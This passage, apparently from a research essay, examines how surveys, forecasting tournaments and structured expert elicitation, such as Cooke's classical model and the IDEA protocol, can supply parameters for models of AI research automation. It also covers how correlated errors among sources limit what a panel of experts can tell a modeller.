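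The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. One explained that some methods fail in small experiments and work only in large ones. Training a model on human feedback, for example, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. This matters to the dispute about whether experiments have to be near the size of frontier models. Another researcher said that a backlog of experiments was waiting for compute, so extra labour would not bring enormous gains. Forethought found the five researchers through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

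*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, conducted for Epoch AI. The researchers spent a lot of their time coding and debugging and relatively little forming hypotheses. All eight expected automation over the following five years to come mainly through engineering, but they disagreed about the pace. Two thought AI would be implementing and running experiments from plain descriptions by 2029, while another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

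The past two years support asking researchers about their work instead of the future. Engineering came first, as all eight expected. The cautious forecasts of its pace look too low, since the workers in METR's 2026 survey already report gains of 40% to 100% in the value of their work, even if they exaggerate somewhat. But the eight also disagreed about present work. Owen asked how much of their time they would save if AI could carry out a well-defined experiment, such as replacing one component of a language model and testing the result. One said 60%, while another said hours or days in a project of several months. If the rest of their work stayed the same, the first would get a labour uplift of 2.5 and the second almost none, and both could be right about their own jobs.

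*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, of 182 invited, held in August and September 2025. The interviewers did not ask for parameter values, but the answers show which parameters researchers consider important. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of these thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad, an ability close to what the AI Futures Model calls research taste.

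Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The average of any survey therefore depends on how many of each group it includes. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail. Sceptics replied that companies have to impress investors, and some participants noted that believers are more likely to join these companies. Company researchers know the most about large experiments, but their employers gain from optimistic answers.

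### Two answers from the same forecasters

A 2022 forecasting tournament offers the clearest comparison between the two kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Some of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that estimates how much training compute transformative AI would need and then projects when spending, better chips and better algorithms will provide it.

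In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) ran the model with the forecasters' numbers and compared the output with the answers the same groups gave when asked directly.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
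| Median year of transformative AI in the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070, asked directly | not asked | 3.75% | 16% |

One passage of the post gives the model's output as 35% and 46% instead of 53% and 65%. Even these lower figures exceed both groups' direct answers by at least 30 percentage points.

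The forecasters were inconsistent. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave this a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, and experts gave 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100, even though a later deadline can't make the event less likely. Experts who answered the 2100 question twice also gave 16.9% during the tournament and 10% afterwards. These errors of a few percentage points are too small to explain, on their own, the gap of about 50 points between the two methods.

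The model itself is a better candidate. The superforecasters supplied numbers only for spending and algorithmic progress. Hadshar had no tournament forecasts for the most important input, the compute that transformative AI requires, so she kept Epoch AI's figures. The 53% therefore combines the superforecasters' numbers with Epoch AI's. She thinks the superforecasters would very likely reject the model's assumptions.

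Epoch AI's part also relied on opinion. Its estimate of the required compute depends on how much text a person has to read to tell an AI's scientific writing from an expert's. Epoch AI polled its own staff for this number and for how many times more text human judges need than an ideal judge. Epoch AI calls the second number perhaps the most subjective in the model, and the middle 70% of its distribution runs from about 10 to 290. Staff polls also supplied the limit of algorithmic progress, the gains from specialised chips, and how well progress in computer vision carries over to transformative AI. Until July 2023, a staff poll supplied the basic rate of algorithmic progress as well. Replacing Epoch AI's opinion with the forecasters' on two inputs moved the median by 16 to 29 years, and nobody knows how far different opinions on the other inputs would have moved it.

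The model also leaves out much of what lies between having enough compute and transforming the economy. The forecasters gave a separate probability for human-level AI, meaning AI that is cheap and can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world comparably. Superforecasters put it at 13% by 2070 and experts at 25%. If human-level AI needs the compute in the model, and 15% growth needs human-level AI, then the superforecasters' answers imply a 25% chance of human-level AI given enough compute, and a 29% chance of 15% growth given human-level AI. For experts, the figures are 38% and 64%.

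On this reading, doubts about the model's central assumption explain roughly half of the superforecasters' gap and about two thirds of the experts', measured on a multiplicative scale. The rest comes from obstacles that arise after human-level AI, such as slow adoption, regulation or a shortage of physical equipment. This seems the most plausible explanation, although the forecasters never gave these conditional probabilities and might not agree with them.

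The comparison shows that asking for parameters gives the modeller a great deal of power over the result. From the forecasters' two cautious inputs, the model produced a probability of 53%, 14 times as high as the 3.75% they stated. The comparison does not show which forecast is better.

The inputs were not especially good either. Superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Hadshar points out that if GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train in August 2022, this forecast was already too low when they made it. The question on algorithmic progress was about image classification, so its answers may not apply to language models, where Ho and colleagues estimated a threefold gain each year. Only 14 to 19 experts answered these questions, and five to seven of them specialised in the relevant fields. Most of the forecasters were not describing work they knew,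 so the main advantage of asking for parameters did not apply to them.

Conditional questions could have revealed which step the forecasters doubted. An organiser could ask how likely human-level AI is if a company trains a model with a stated amount of compute, and then how likely rapid growth is if human-level AI exists. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar, asking eight experts and ten superforecasters for the chance that AI progress becomes more than three times as fast if AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. This question removes most of the uncertainty about timing, and forecasters don't have to estimate an exact speed-up. Asking about several thresholds, such as 3, 10 and 30, would give a modeller a distribution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*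 describes a later round in which a regular panel answered questions that also focused on how AI might speed up its own development.

### How well researchers judge research

Any survey about research taste assumes that researchers can recognise good research choices. The TASTE benchmark tests part of this assumption. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 experiment proposals, with four people judging each one. Initial agreement was only 53%.

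Weak agreement does not necessarily mean that the judges have no skill. If each judge independently picks the better of two proposals with probability p, two judges agree with probability

p² + (1−p)²

Agreement of 53% then means each judge is right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% means about 80%. The true accuracy would be lower if the judges share the same mistakes, or if some pairs are much harder to judge than others. For example, judges who are always right on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest also agree 68% of the time, but are right only 68% of the time. TASTE cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody ran the proposed experiments.

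Discussion raised agreement from 59% to 68% for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, but agreement across all judgments fell from 53% to 49%. Agreement reached 83% when a confident judge rated one of two proposals for the same question at least two points higher on a five-point scale, though this covered fewer than 20 pairs. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments with such a gap and estimated human accuracy at 77%. Researchers seem able to recognise large differences in quality and to know, after discussion, when they have seen one, but they were close to guessing on most pairs.

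The recorded discussions show that careful reading would remove only part of the disagreement. In 17% of cases, one judge had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, the judges had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A single taste parameter has to include both of these last two kinds of disagreement, although experiments could eventually settle only the factual kind.

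The test was harder than real life in some ways. One AI system wrote all the proposals and filtered out the weaker ones, so they probably differed less in quality than the ideas of a median and a top researcher. The judges had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety and sometimes assessed proposals outside their specialities. TASTE therefore does not refute the claim that the best researchers have three or four times the taste of the median.

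But it does suggest a reason to distrust that number. People who rate their colleagues' taste usually know how the colleagues' projects turned out. If researchers can barely agree beforehand on which proposals are better, some apparent taste may be luck, and the luckiest person in a large company will look exceptional even if everyone chooses equally well. Respondents could instead predict the results of experiments that are still running, which would test their judgment before luck can influence it.

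## Structured elicitation and how well it performs

Asking researchers to predict the results of experiments that are still running would test their research taste and show how far to trust the uncertainty they attach to their other answers. Analysts of nuclear accidents, volcanoes and medical treatments use checks of this kind in structured elicitation, where a fixed protocol sets how experts state their probabilities, what they learn about one another's answers and how the organisers combine the results. The polls of AI researchers in the previous section were much less formal.

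### Four protocols

Organisers can ask about uncertainty by naming a probability and asking for the matching value. For example, they can ask for the 5th percentile, the value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below. They can also divide the possible values into intervals and ask how likely each one is. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares the main protocols for use in health care. All four protocols described here ask for the lower and upper bounds first, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay too close to it.

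In Delphi, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise, and the cycle repeats. The protocol doesn't prescribe how to ask for percentiles. Classic Delphi ends when the answers agree closely enough, but studies of single values have set that threshold anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority instead runs a fixed number of rounds and then averages the experts' distributions.

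The Sheffield framework (SHELF) brings the experts together. Each expert first works privately with a facilitator's help to give a distribution, as percentiles or as probabilities for intervals. The group then sees the individual answers, discusses why they differ and agrees on one distribution. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow.

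*Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) describes the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first clarify the questions, then privately answer each one in three or four steps. In the four-step version, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. They then compare their answers with the others', discuss the differences with a facilitator, and answer again in private. The organisers average these second answers, so the experts don't need to reach agreement.

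In Cooke's classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts usually give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each quantity. They don't need to see one another's answers. They also answer seed questions, which the organisers can check and use to give more weight to experts who do well. Organisers can use the same weights in IDEA.

The way organisers average the experts' answers also affects the result. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a cut in compute would leave research at 0.2 to 0.4 times its normal speed, and another is 90% sure of 0.6 to 0.8. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 0.4 to 0.6, where neither expects the answer to be. Averaging their probabilities gives a range from just above 0.2 to just below 0.8, which preserves the disagreement. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017)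 reports that averaged percentiles failed a standard statistical test of calibration in 18 of 33 studies.

Soares and colleagues found little or no empirical evidence for choosing between the protocols. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from studies that use Cooke's model, because they all include questions with known answers.

### Scoring two experts on ten seed questions

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value falls in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time, from lowest to highest. Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, answer ten seed questions, and for each expert the organisers count how many true values fall in each of that expert's intervals.

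| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Ben's 90% ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, so he is badly overconfident. To turn the counts into a score, let n be the number of seed questions, pᵢ the expected share of answers in each interval and sᵢ the observed share. The mismatch is

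T = 2n · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where an empty interval adds nothing to the sum. For Ana, the sum is 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives a T of 1.5. Ben's sum is 0.75 and his T is 15.

The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Cooke approximates it using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives 0.68 for Ana and 0.0018 for Ben.

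An expert could do well on this test by giving enormous ranges with carefully placed medians, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. If rᵢ is the share of the question's whole plausible range that lies in each of the expert's intervals, the information score for that question is

Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Suppose Ben's average information score is 2 and Ana's is 1. His combined score is 0.0036 and hers is 0.68, so Ana gets 99.5% of the weight and Ben 0.5%. In practice Ben would probably get nothing, because Cooke's model excludes experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is also needed to make honesty the best long-run strategy for an expert who wants to maximize their weight.

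Ten questions are a small sample for weights that differ so much. If one more true value had fallen just below Ana's 5th percentile instead of just above it, her counts would be 2, 3, 5 and 0, and her accuracy score would drop from 0.68 to 0.24. She would still far outweigh Ben, but her weight relative to an equally good colleague with better luck would fall by almost two thirds.

### Do the weights improve accuracy?

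*Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate. Researchers disagree about whether weighting experts by performance beats a simple average.

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when tested on the same seed questions that set the weights. This is weak evidence, because the weights were fitted to those questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore also used cross-validation. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage in combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

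That remaining advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy score was only about 75% as high. This trade-off is questionable for a modeller who wants to know the chance that r is above 1, because a range that is slightly too narrow can wrongly exclude one side of the threshold.

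Critics have found smaller benefits or none. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but they found no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and the record so far has equal numbers of heads and tails, so the experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast then gives the removed tail a probability of only 32%. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction.

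The bias is real, but the example also illustrates the critics' worry that the weights depend heavily on luck, since one toss can change the relative weights fourfold. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable reviews, but other researchers, using a larger set of studies, also found a significant advantage on held-out questions.

Asking experts for distributions may matter more than weighting experts by performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 seed questions. Compared with an equal-weighted combination of the experts' medians, combining their full distributions with equal weights and then taking the median improved predictions by 46%. Performance weights raised the improvement to 65%, so about 70% of the gain did not require scoring the experts. In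 *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke also reports that experts make extreme errors so often that an average of their single-number forecasts may not stabilise as more are added.

The benefit of weighting also depends on who is on the panel. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights on held-out questions by a factor of 1.5 when the best expert had an accuracy score above 0.05, and by only 1.1 otherwise. The number of experts and the number of seed questions had no clear relation to this advantage. An organiser should therefore combine the judgments both ways, and prefer equal weights if performance weights do no better on held-out questions.

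### Ice sheets and sea level

Climate scientists face a similar problem to AI modellers. Satellites have observed the ice sheets for only about 25 years, and models of ice movement leave out or poorly represent important processes. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used Cooke's model to estimate how much ice from Greenland and Antarctica will raise sea levels.

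The organisers invited 31 specialists, and 22 attended one of two workshops, in the United States and Britain. The organisers dropped the answers of two experts who had misread the questions despite receiving a briefing note and training beforehand. The experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea, for three ice sheets, two temperature paths and four dates, or 72 quantities in all. They also answered 16 seed questions. A typical seed question from an earlier study was how much mass Iceland's main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost on average in 2009/2010.

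The experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.00000001 to 0.52. Bamber and colleagues kept the eight experts who scored above 0.01, and two of them received 58% of the total weight. For warming of 5 °C by 2100, the combined distribution for sea-level rise from the ice sheets has a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm.

The weights given to the eight experts barely mattered. The median, excluding the 8 cm from continuing the existing trend, is 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights. Excluding experts mattered more. In a simpler calculation that treats the ice processes as independent, the median is 81 cm with equal weights for all 20 experts and 51 cm with only the two best scorers.

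The best-scoring experts in the two workshops gave similar medians, 48 cm for the American panel and 42 cm for the European panel. This shows that the procedure gives fairly repeatable answers, but experts who read the same research can make the same mistakes. Nobody will know for decades whether the 20 experts or the two best scorers were closer to the true value.

### The pilot on faster AI progress

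In the nearest AI example, an August 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for the probability of a precisely defined event instead of a distribution for a parameter. The event is a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress three times as fast.

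Effective compute is hard to measure across such different systems, so the organisers asked participants to imagine a panel of experts judging how much economic value each model could provide. They defined effective compute growth between two models as the factor by which a team using the older methods would have to scale up its compute to match the newer model, given about three months to adapt. METR still saw signs that some participants interpreted the concepts differently.

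The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. METR concludes that seeing such a result would resolve most of the disagreement.

The convergence came almost entirely from the superforecasters. Assuming that AI can do months-long research projects barely changed the experts' forecasts, which is odd if they think automated research would cause the acceleration. They may have considered such success nearly certain already, or thought that something else, such as compute, would decide the outcome. The superforecasters' figures also suggest doubt that AI will succeed at these projects. A person who held both of their median views could give AI at most a 44% chance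 of success (0.08/0.18). Group medians don't have to obey this rule, so the calculation is only a guide.

Other conditions produced less agreement. The forecasting experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. A high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed anyone's forecast, because many participants already expected AI to reach it by 2027.

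The two groups also disagreed about what acceleration would do to society. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups gave higher forecasts when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. The experts generally thought threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were split on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

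A modeller can't put the 20% directly into an equation for S, because effective compute includes hardware. Suppose physical compute and better software each contributed half of the past growth in effective compute, on a logarithmic scale. If physical compute keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must become five times as fast for effective compute to grow three times as fast. Both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, so the event they were forecasting probably requires much more than a threefold acceleration in software.

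METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts were not a representative sample, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The organisers checked how forecasts varied with accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions, which can reveal overconfidence but don't test whether someone understands AI research.

### Designing a question about scarce compute

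Suppose a modeller wants a distribution for one quantity, the speed of AI research with a tenth of the experiment compute. The Slack poll of six researchers gave a median of 0.6. A proper elicitation would start with a tighter definition:

*From tomorrow, every leading AI company has a tenth of the compute it had planned to use for research experiments. Staff, AI assistants and final training runs stay as planned. After three months of adjustment, how fast does the companies' software efficiency grow over the following year, as a fraction of the speed it would otherwise have had?*

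Each condition prevents a different misunderstanding. If only one company lost its compute, it could copy its rivals' discoveries and would hardly seem to slow down. AI assistants run on the same chips as experiments, but their work counts as labour in the models, so cutting compute for both would exaggerate the effect of scarce experiment compute. The three months give teams time to redesign their experiments. The organisers also have to explain what half speed means. If software efficiency would have grown ninefold in the year, half speed is threefold growth, because two years of threefold growth multiply to ninefold.

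The modeller can also use the answer to calculate the speed-up from having ten times as many researchers on the original chips. The constant-elasticity function scales in proportion to its inputs, so this speed-up is ten times the answer. An answer of 0.3 implies a threefold speed-up. This assumes that the extra researchers lose nothing by working in parallel.

But one question can't determine ρ, because the answer also depends on the compute weight. With ρ at 0, raising that weight from one third to two thirds lowers the answer from 0.46 to 0.22, a bigger change than moving ρ from 0 to −0.4 with equal weights. The organisers should therefore also ask about a hundredth of the compute, where, with equal weights, ρ values of 0 and −0.4 give 0.10 and 0.04. They could also ask how the answers are related, as Bamber and colleagues did for the ice sheets: if the speed with a tenth of the compute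 is above your median, how likely is the speed with a hundredth to be above your median too?

Bamber and colleagues suggest a panel of at least about six experts and see diminishing returns above 20. The members should come from different companies and include both people who allocate compute and people who run experiments. Researchers who have moved between a leading company and a university would be especially valuable, because they have worked with both large and small budgets. The organisers should also report who declined to take part, since employers may forbid the people with the best information from answering.

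Seed questions are the hardest part. A question about next month's benchmark scores mostly tests whether someone follows the news. Better questions would ask about the effects of changing compute:

- Companies have records of times when a team's allocation was cut or a cluster failed. Experts from other teams could estimate how many of the planned experiments still finished, or how late the project was.
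- The organisers could give AI agents the same research tasks with 4 and 40 GPU-hours, and ask experts to predict the ratio of the improvements before the runs finish.
- Experts could estimate what share of a set of training methods that worked in small runs also worked in runs 100 times larger, if a company is willing to disclose the result.

Each type of question differs from the target in some way. A brief outage understates the damage because people can catch up on other work, and small tasks for agents may not need large experiments. Mixing the types across about 16 questions, the number in the ice-sheet study, would at least keep the weights from depending on one kind of mismatch.

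The experts could then follow the IDEA steps by giving percentiles privately, discussing their reasons and answering privately again. Suppose Ana's final percentiles for the speed with a tenth of the compute are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.7, while Ben's are 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. If the organisers spread probability evenly within each interval, the chance that the answer is between 0.55 and 0.65 is 51% with equal weights and 13% with the weights from the seed questions above. The modeller should run the simulation with both distributions, because a result that depends on ignoring Ben is only as reliable as the seed questions used to weight his answers.

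### From seed questions to an unprecedented situation

Cross-validation shows that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that the answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, so cross-validation doesn't test whether the experts do well on those too.

Some of the skill should carry over. Ben's ranges on the seed questions are much too narrow, and he has no obvious reason to become more cautious when the questions get harder. A good score is less informative, because Ana may know how wide her ranges should be for familiar projects and still not realise how much wider they should be for a situation nobody has seen. Soares and colleagues also warn that performance weights can favour well-informed but biased experts. A company researcher might predict outages perfectly and still want to believe that compute will not limit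 automated research.

Research on sea level gives reason for caution. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* points out that the conditions for useful expert judgment are hard to meet when poorly understood processes produce an outcome never observed before, and that assessments of future sea level have diverged in recent decades as knowledge improved. Bamber and colleagues likewise found that experts had become more uncertain since the previous major climate assessment. If learning more can lead experts to widen their ranges, today's ranges may be too narrow, even those from experts who do well on seed questions.

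Organisers can partly test whether the weights transfer by setting them with questions about twofold cuts in compute and then checking them on tenfold cuts. If the best experts on small cuts are also the best on large ones, that is some evidence for relying on them for cuts slightly larger than tenfold. If their advantage disappears, equal weights are safer. This would be a harder test than ordinary cross-validation, which splits questions of the same kind at random.

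Another option is to link a question that is hard to resolve to one that will be answered soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes such a study of biological risk. Forecasters predicted the results of a randomized trial testing whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and said in advance how different results would change their long-run forecasts. After they learned the results and saw one another's forecasts, their risk estimates moved closer together. The study can't show which of the two caused the convergence, or whether the narrower range is more accurate. AI researchers could do the same with a trial that varies experiment compute, by stating beforehand what each result would imply for ρ.

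How far experts must extrapolate depends on how much the ratio of labour to compute changes. A tenfold cut in compute per researcher is unusual, but some researchers have experienced something like it when changing jobs. If total compute stays fixed, a thousandfold increase in research labour leaves each researcher with a thousandth of the compute, and a millionfold increase leaves a millionth. Seed questions could plausibly support an elicited range for the first few steps of such a forecast. For a millionfold increase, the experts would be extrapolating with an implicit equation, so the modeller might as well use an explicit one.

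## When the sources share their errors

People who combine estimates from several experts or studies expect some of the errors to cancel out. If one source puts β too high and another puts it too low, their average is probably closer to the truth than either. But if every source makes the same mistake, the average contains it too, and ten estimates that agree may carry little more information than one.

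### How many independent sources a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, all sources have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of sources has the same error correlation c. If v is the variance of one source's error, the average of n sources has an error variance of

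v · (1 + (n−1)c) / n

An average of m independent sources would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)c)

For 12 experts and a c of 0.6, the effective number of experts is 12/7.6, or about 1.6. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/c, so adding more experts can't raise it above 1.7.

| Error correlation c | 5 sources | 12 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
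|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". The limits follow from treating each expert's error as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. When c is 0.6, the shared part makes up 60% of the variance, and averaging reduces only the other 40%.

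The shared part of the error also can't be seen in the answers, because it moves them all by the same amount. With a c of 0.6, the spread of the experts' answers is only 63% (the square root of 0.4) of what it would be if errors of the same size were independent. A modeller who judges a panel's reliability by how closely its members agree will therefore trust it more as more of the total error is shared.

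### How strongly experts' errors correlate

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled why experts' answers resemble each other and reviewed earlier measurements. In one study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine sold each year, and their answers had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies in the review found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

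Using these figures as c in the formula would exaggerate the problem, because they are correlations between answers, not between errors. Good forecasters' answers rise and fall together partly because the true values do. Suppose the true values vary from question to question as much as the errors do, and the errors are unrelated to the truth. Then a correlation of 0.6 between answers means a correlation of only 0.2 between errors, and the 13 people at *Time* would be worth 3.8 independent forecasters instead of 1.6.

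Seed questions let researchers measure c. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined every study in the TU Delft database of expert judgments. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts were correlated, methods that allowed for this produced better forecasts. *Combining Judgements from Correlated Experts* (Wilson and Farrow, 2018) reports on 45 studies and similarly finds that Bayesian methods that include the correlations generally do better than methods that ignore them.

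Nobody appears to have measured c for the parameters of AI progress models, since almost none of the true values are known. The 0.6 in the example is illustrative. The case for a high c in this field comes from tracing where the estimates came from.

### Four routes to a shared error

People in the same community who read the same things tend to make the same mistakes, because misleading evidence can mislead all of them, even if they disagree about how to interpret it. Broomell and Budescu's model lets us calculate how little such disagreement helps. Suppose two experts rely on the same two pieces of evidence. One gives them weights of two thirds and one third, and the other reverses the weights. The experts' answers have a correlation of 0.8 even if the two pieces of evidence are unrelated, and 0.93 if the two pieces have a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

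The community that builds AI progress models is small. Epoch AI thanks Kokotajlo and Greenblatt for their feedback on *GATE*, and it polled its own staff for several inputs to its Direct Approach. In April 2025, Forethought argued for weaker compute bottlenecks based partly on Kokotajlo and Lifland's then-unpublished survey of eight researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland, in turn, used Forethought's interviews with five researchers. A reader who treats the two groups' views as separate confirmation counts some of the same 13 people twice.

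Experts can also share an error because they use the same dataset. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision-maker should combine opinions that depend on shared information. Suppose ten experts have all read the same study, each has also read one study that no other expert has read, and all 11 studies are equally reliable. If each expert averages the two studies they know and a modeller then averages the experts, the shared study gets half the weight. The result is only as precise as an average of 3.6 studies, although the panel has read 11. The modeller would get a much more precise estimate by asking the experts for the studies and averaging those.

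A modeller may also copy a number from an earlier model. Kwa took some of the parameter values in METR's simple model from other models. The simple model's result shows that the conclusions of the larger AI Futures Model don't depend on having 33 parameters, but it is weaker evidence that the values are right, because simplifying a model doesn't correct a value that both versions use.

Finally, people may know a model's output before they choose its inputs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. The team worked on the detailed timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when changing the dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of some milestones, but otherwise the team mainly used the forecasts to explain reasoning it already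 had. That is a legitimate use for a model, but the agreement between the scenario and the forecasts is not evidence for either, because both express the same people's judgment.

### A number from factories

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* introduced Oberfield and Raval's 2014 manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 into the argument about a software intelligence explosion. It offered the figure as "just one example" from the wider economy, and Forethought quoted the passage in its reply of 4 April 2025.

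By then the number had appeared on both sides of the debate, but it came from a single measurement. Forethought's range for ρ, −1.2 to −0.15, must draw on other measurements, but the text names none of them, so a reader can't tell how many there are or whether they overlap with Oberfield and Raval's. Whitfill and Wu's later study of four AI companies added a second source of evidence, with data from AI research itself.

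Two estimates can be similar without one being copied from the other. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 is very close to the upper end of Forethought's range, but its modellers derived it from researchers' estimates of how their work would go with more or less compute.

### One rate of software progress in several models

*GATE*, published in March 2025, states that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. It cites three studies that measured this, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), and Ho and colleagues (2024). The last two come from overlapping teams, since Erdil and Besiroglu also co-wrote the 2024 study. They and Ho also helped to build *GATE*.

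The estimates of r rest on little data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises work by Erdil and colleagues on chess, computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, which are programs that solve logical problems. For every field except chess, the only figure available for output was an average growth rate from earlier research. Epoch AI describes the method as a Bayesian update on "a single data point". Forethought then adjusted the computer vision result from 1.4 to 1.2. Both values depend on the same measured rate of progress and the same measure of research effort, so their rough agreement is not independent evidence.

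The median r is above 1 in all four fields, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because all four use the same method and the same kind of input data, the number of authors publishing relevant work. If research effort grew twice as fast as the number of authors, perhaps because each author had more computing power every year, then all four values of r are about twice as high as they should be. For chess, the researchers instead measured input by the number of tests run on proposed changes to the program, and r was 0.83. With a standard error of 0.15, that doesn't rule out a value above 1, but chess is the best check on the other four because it doesn't share their input measure.

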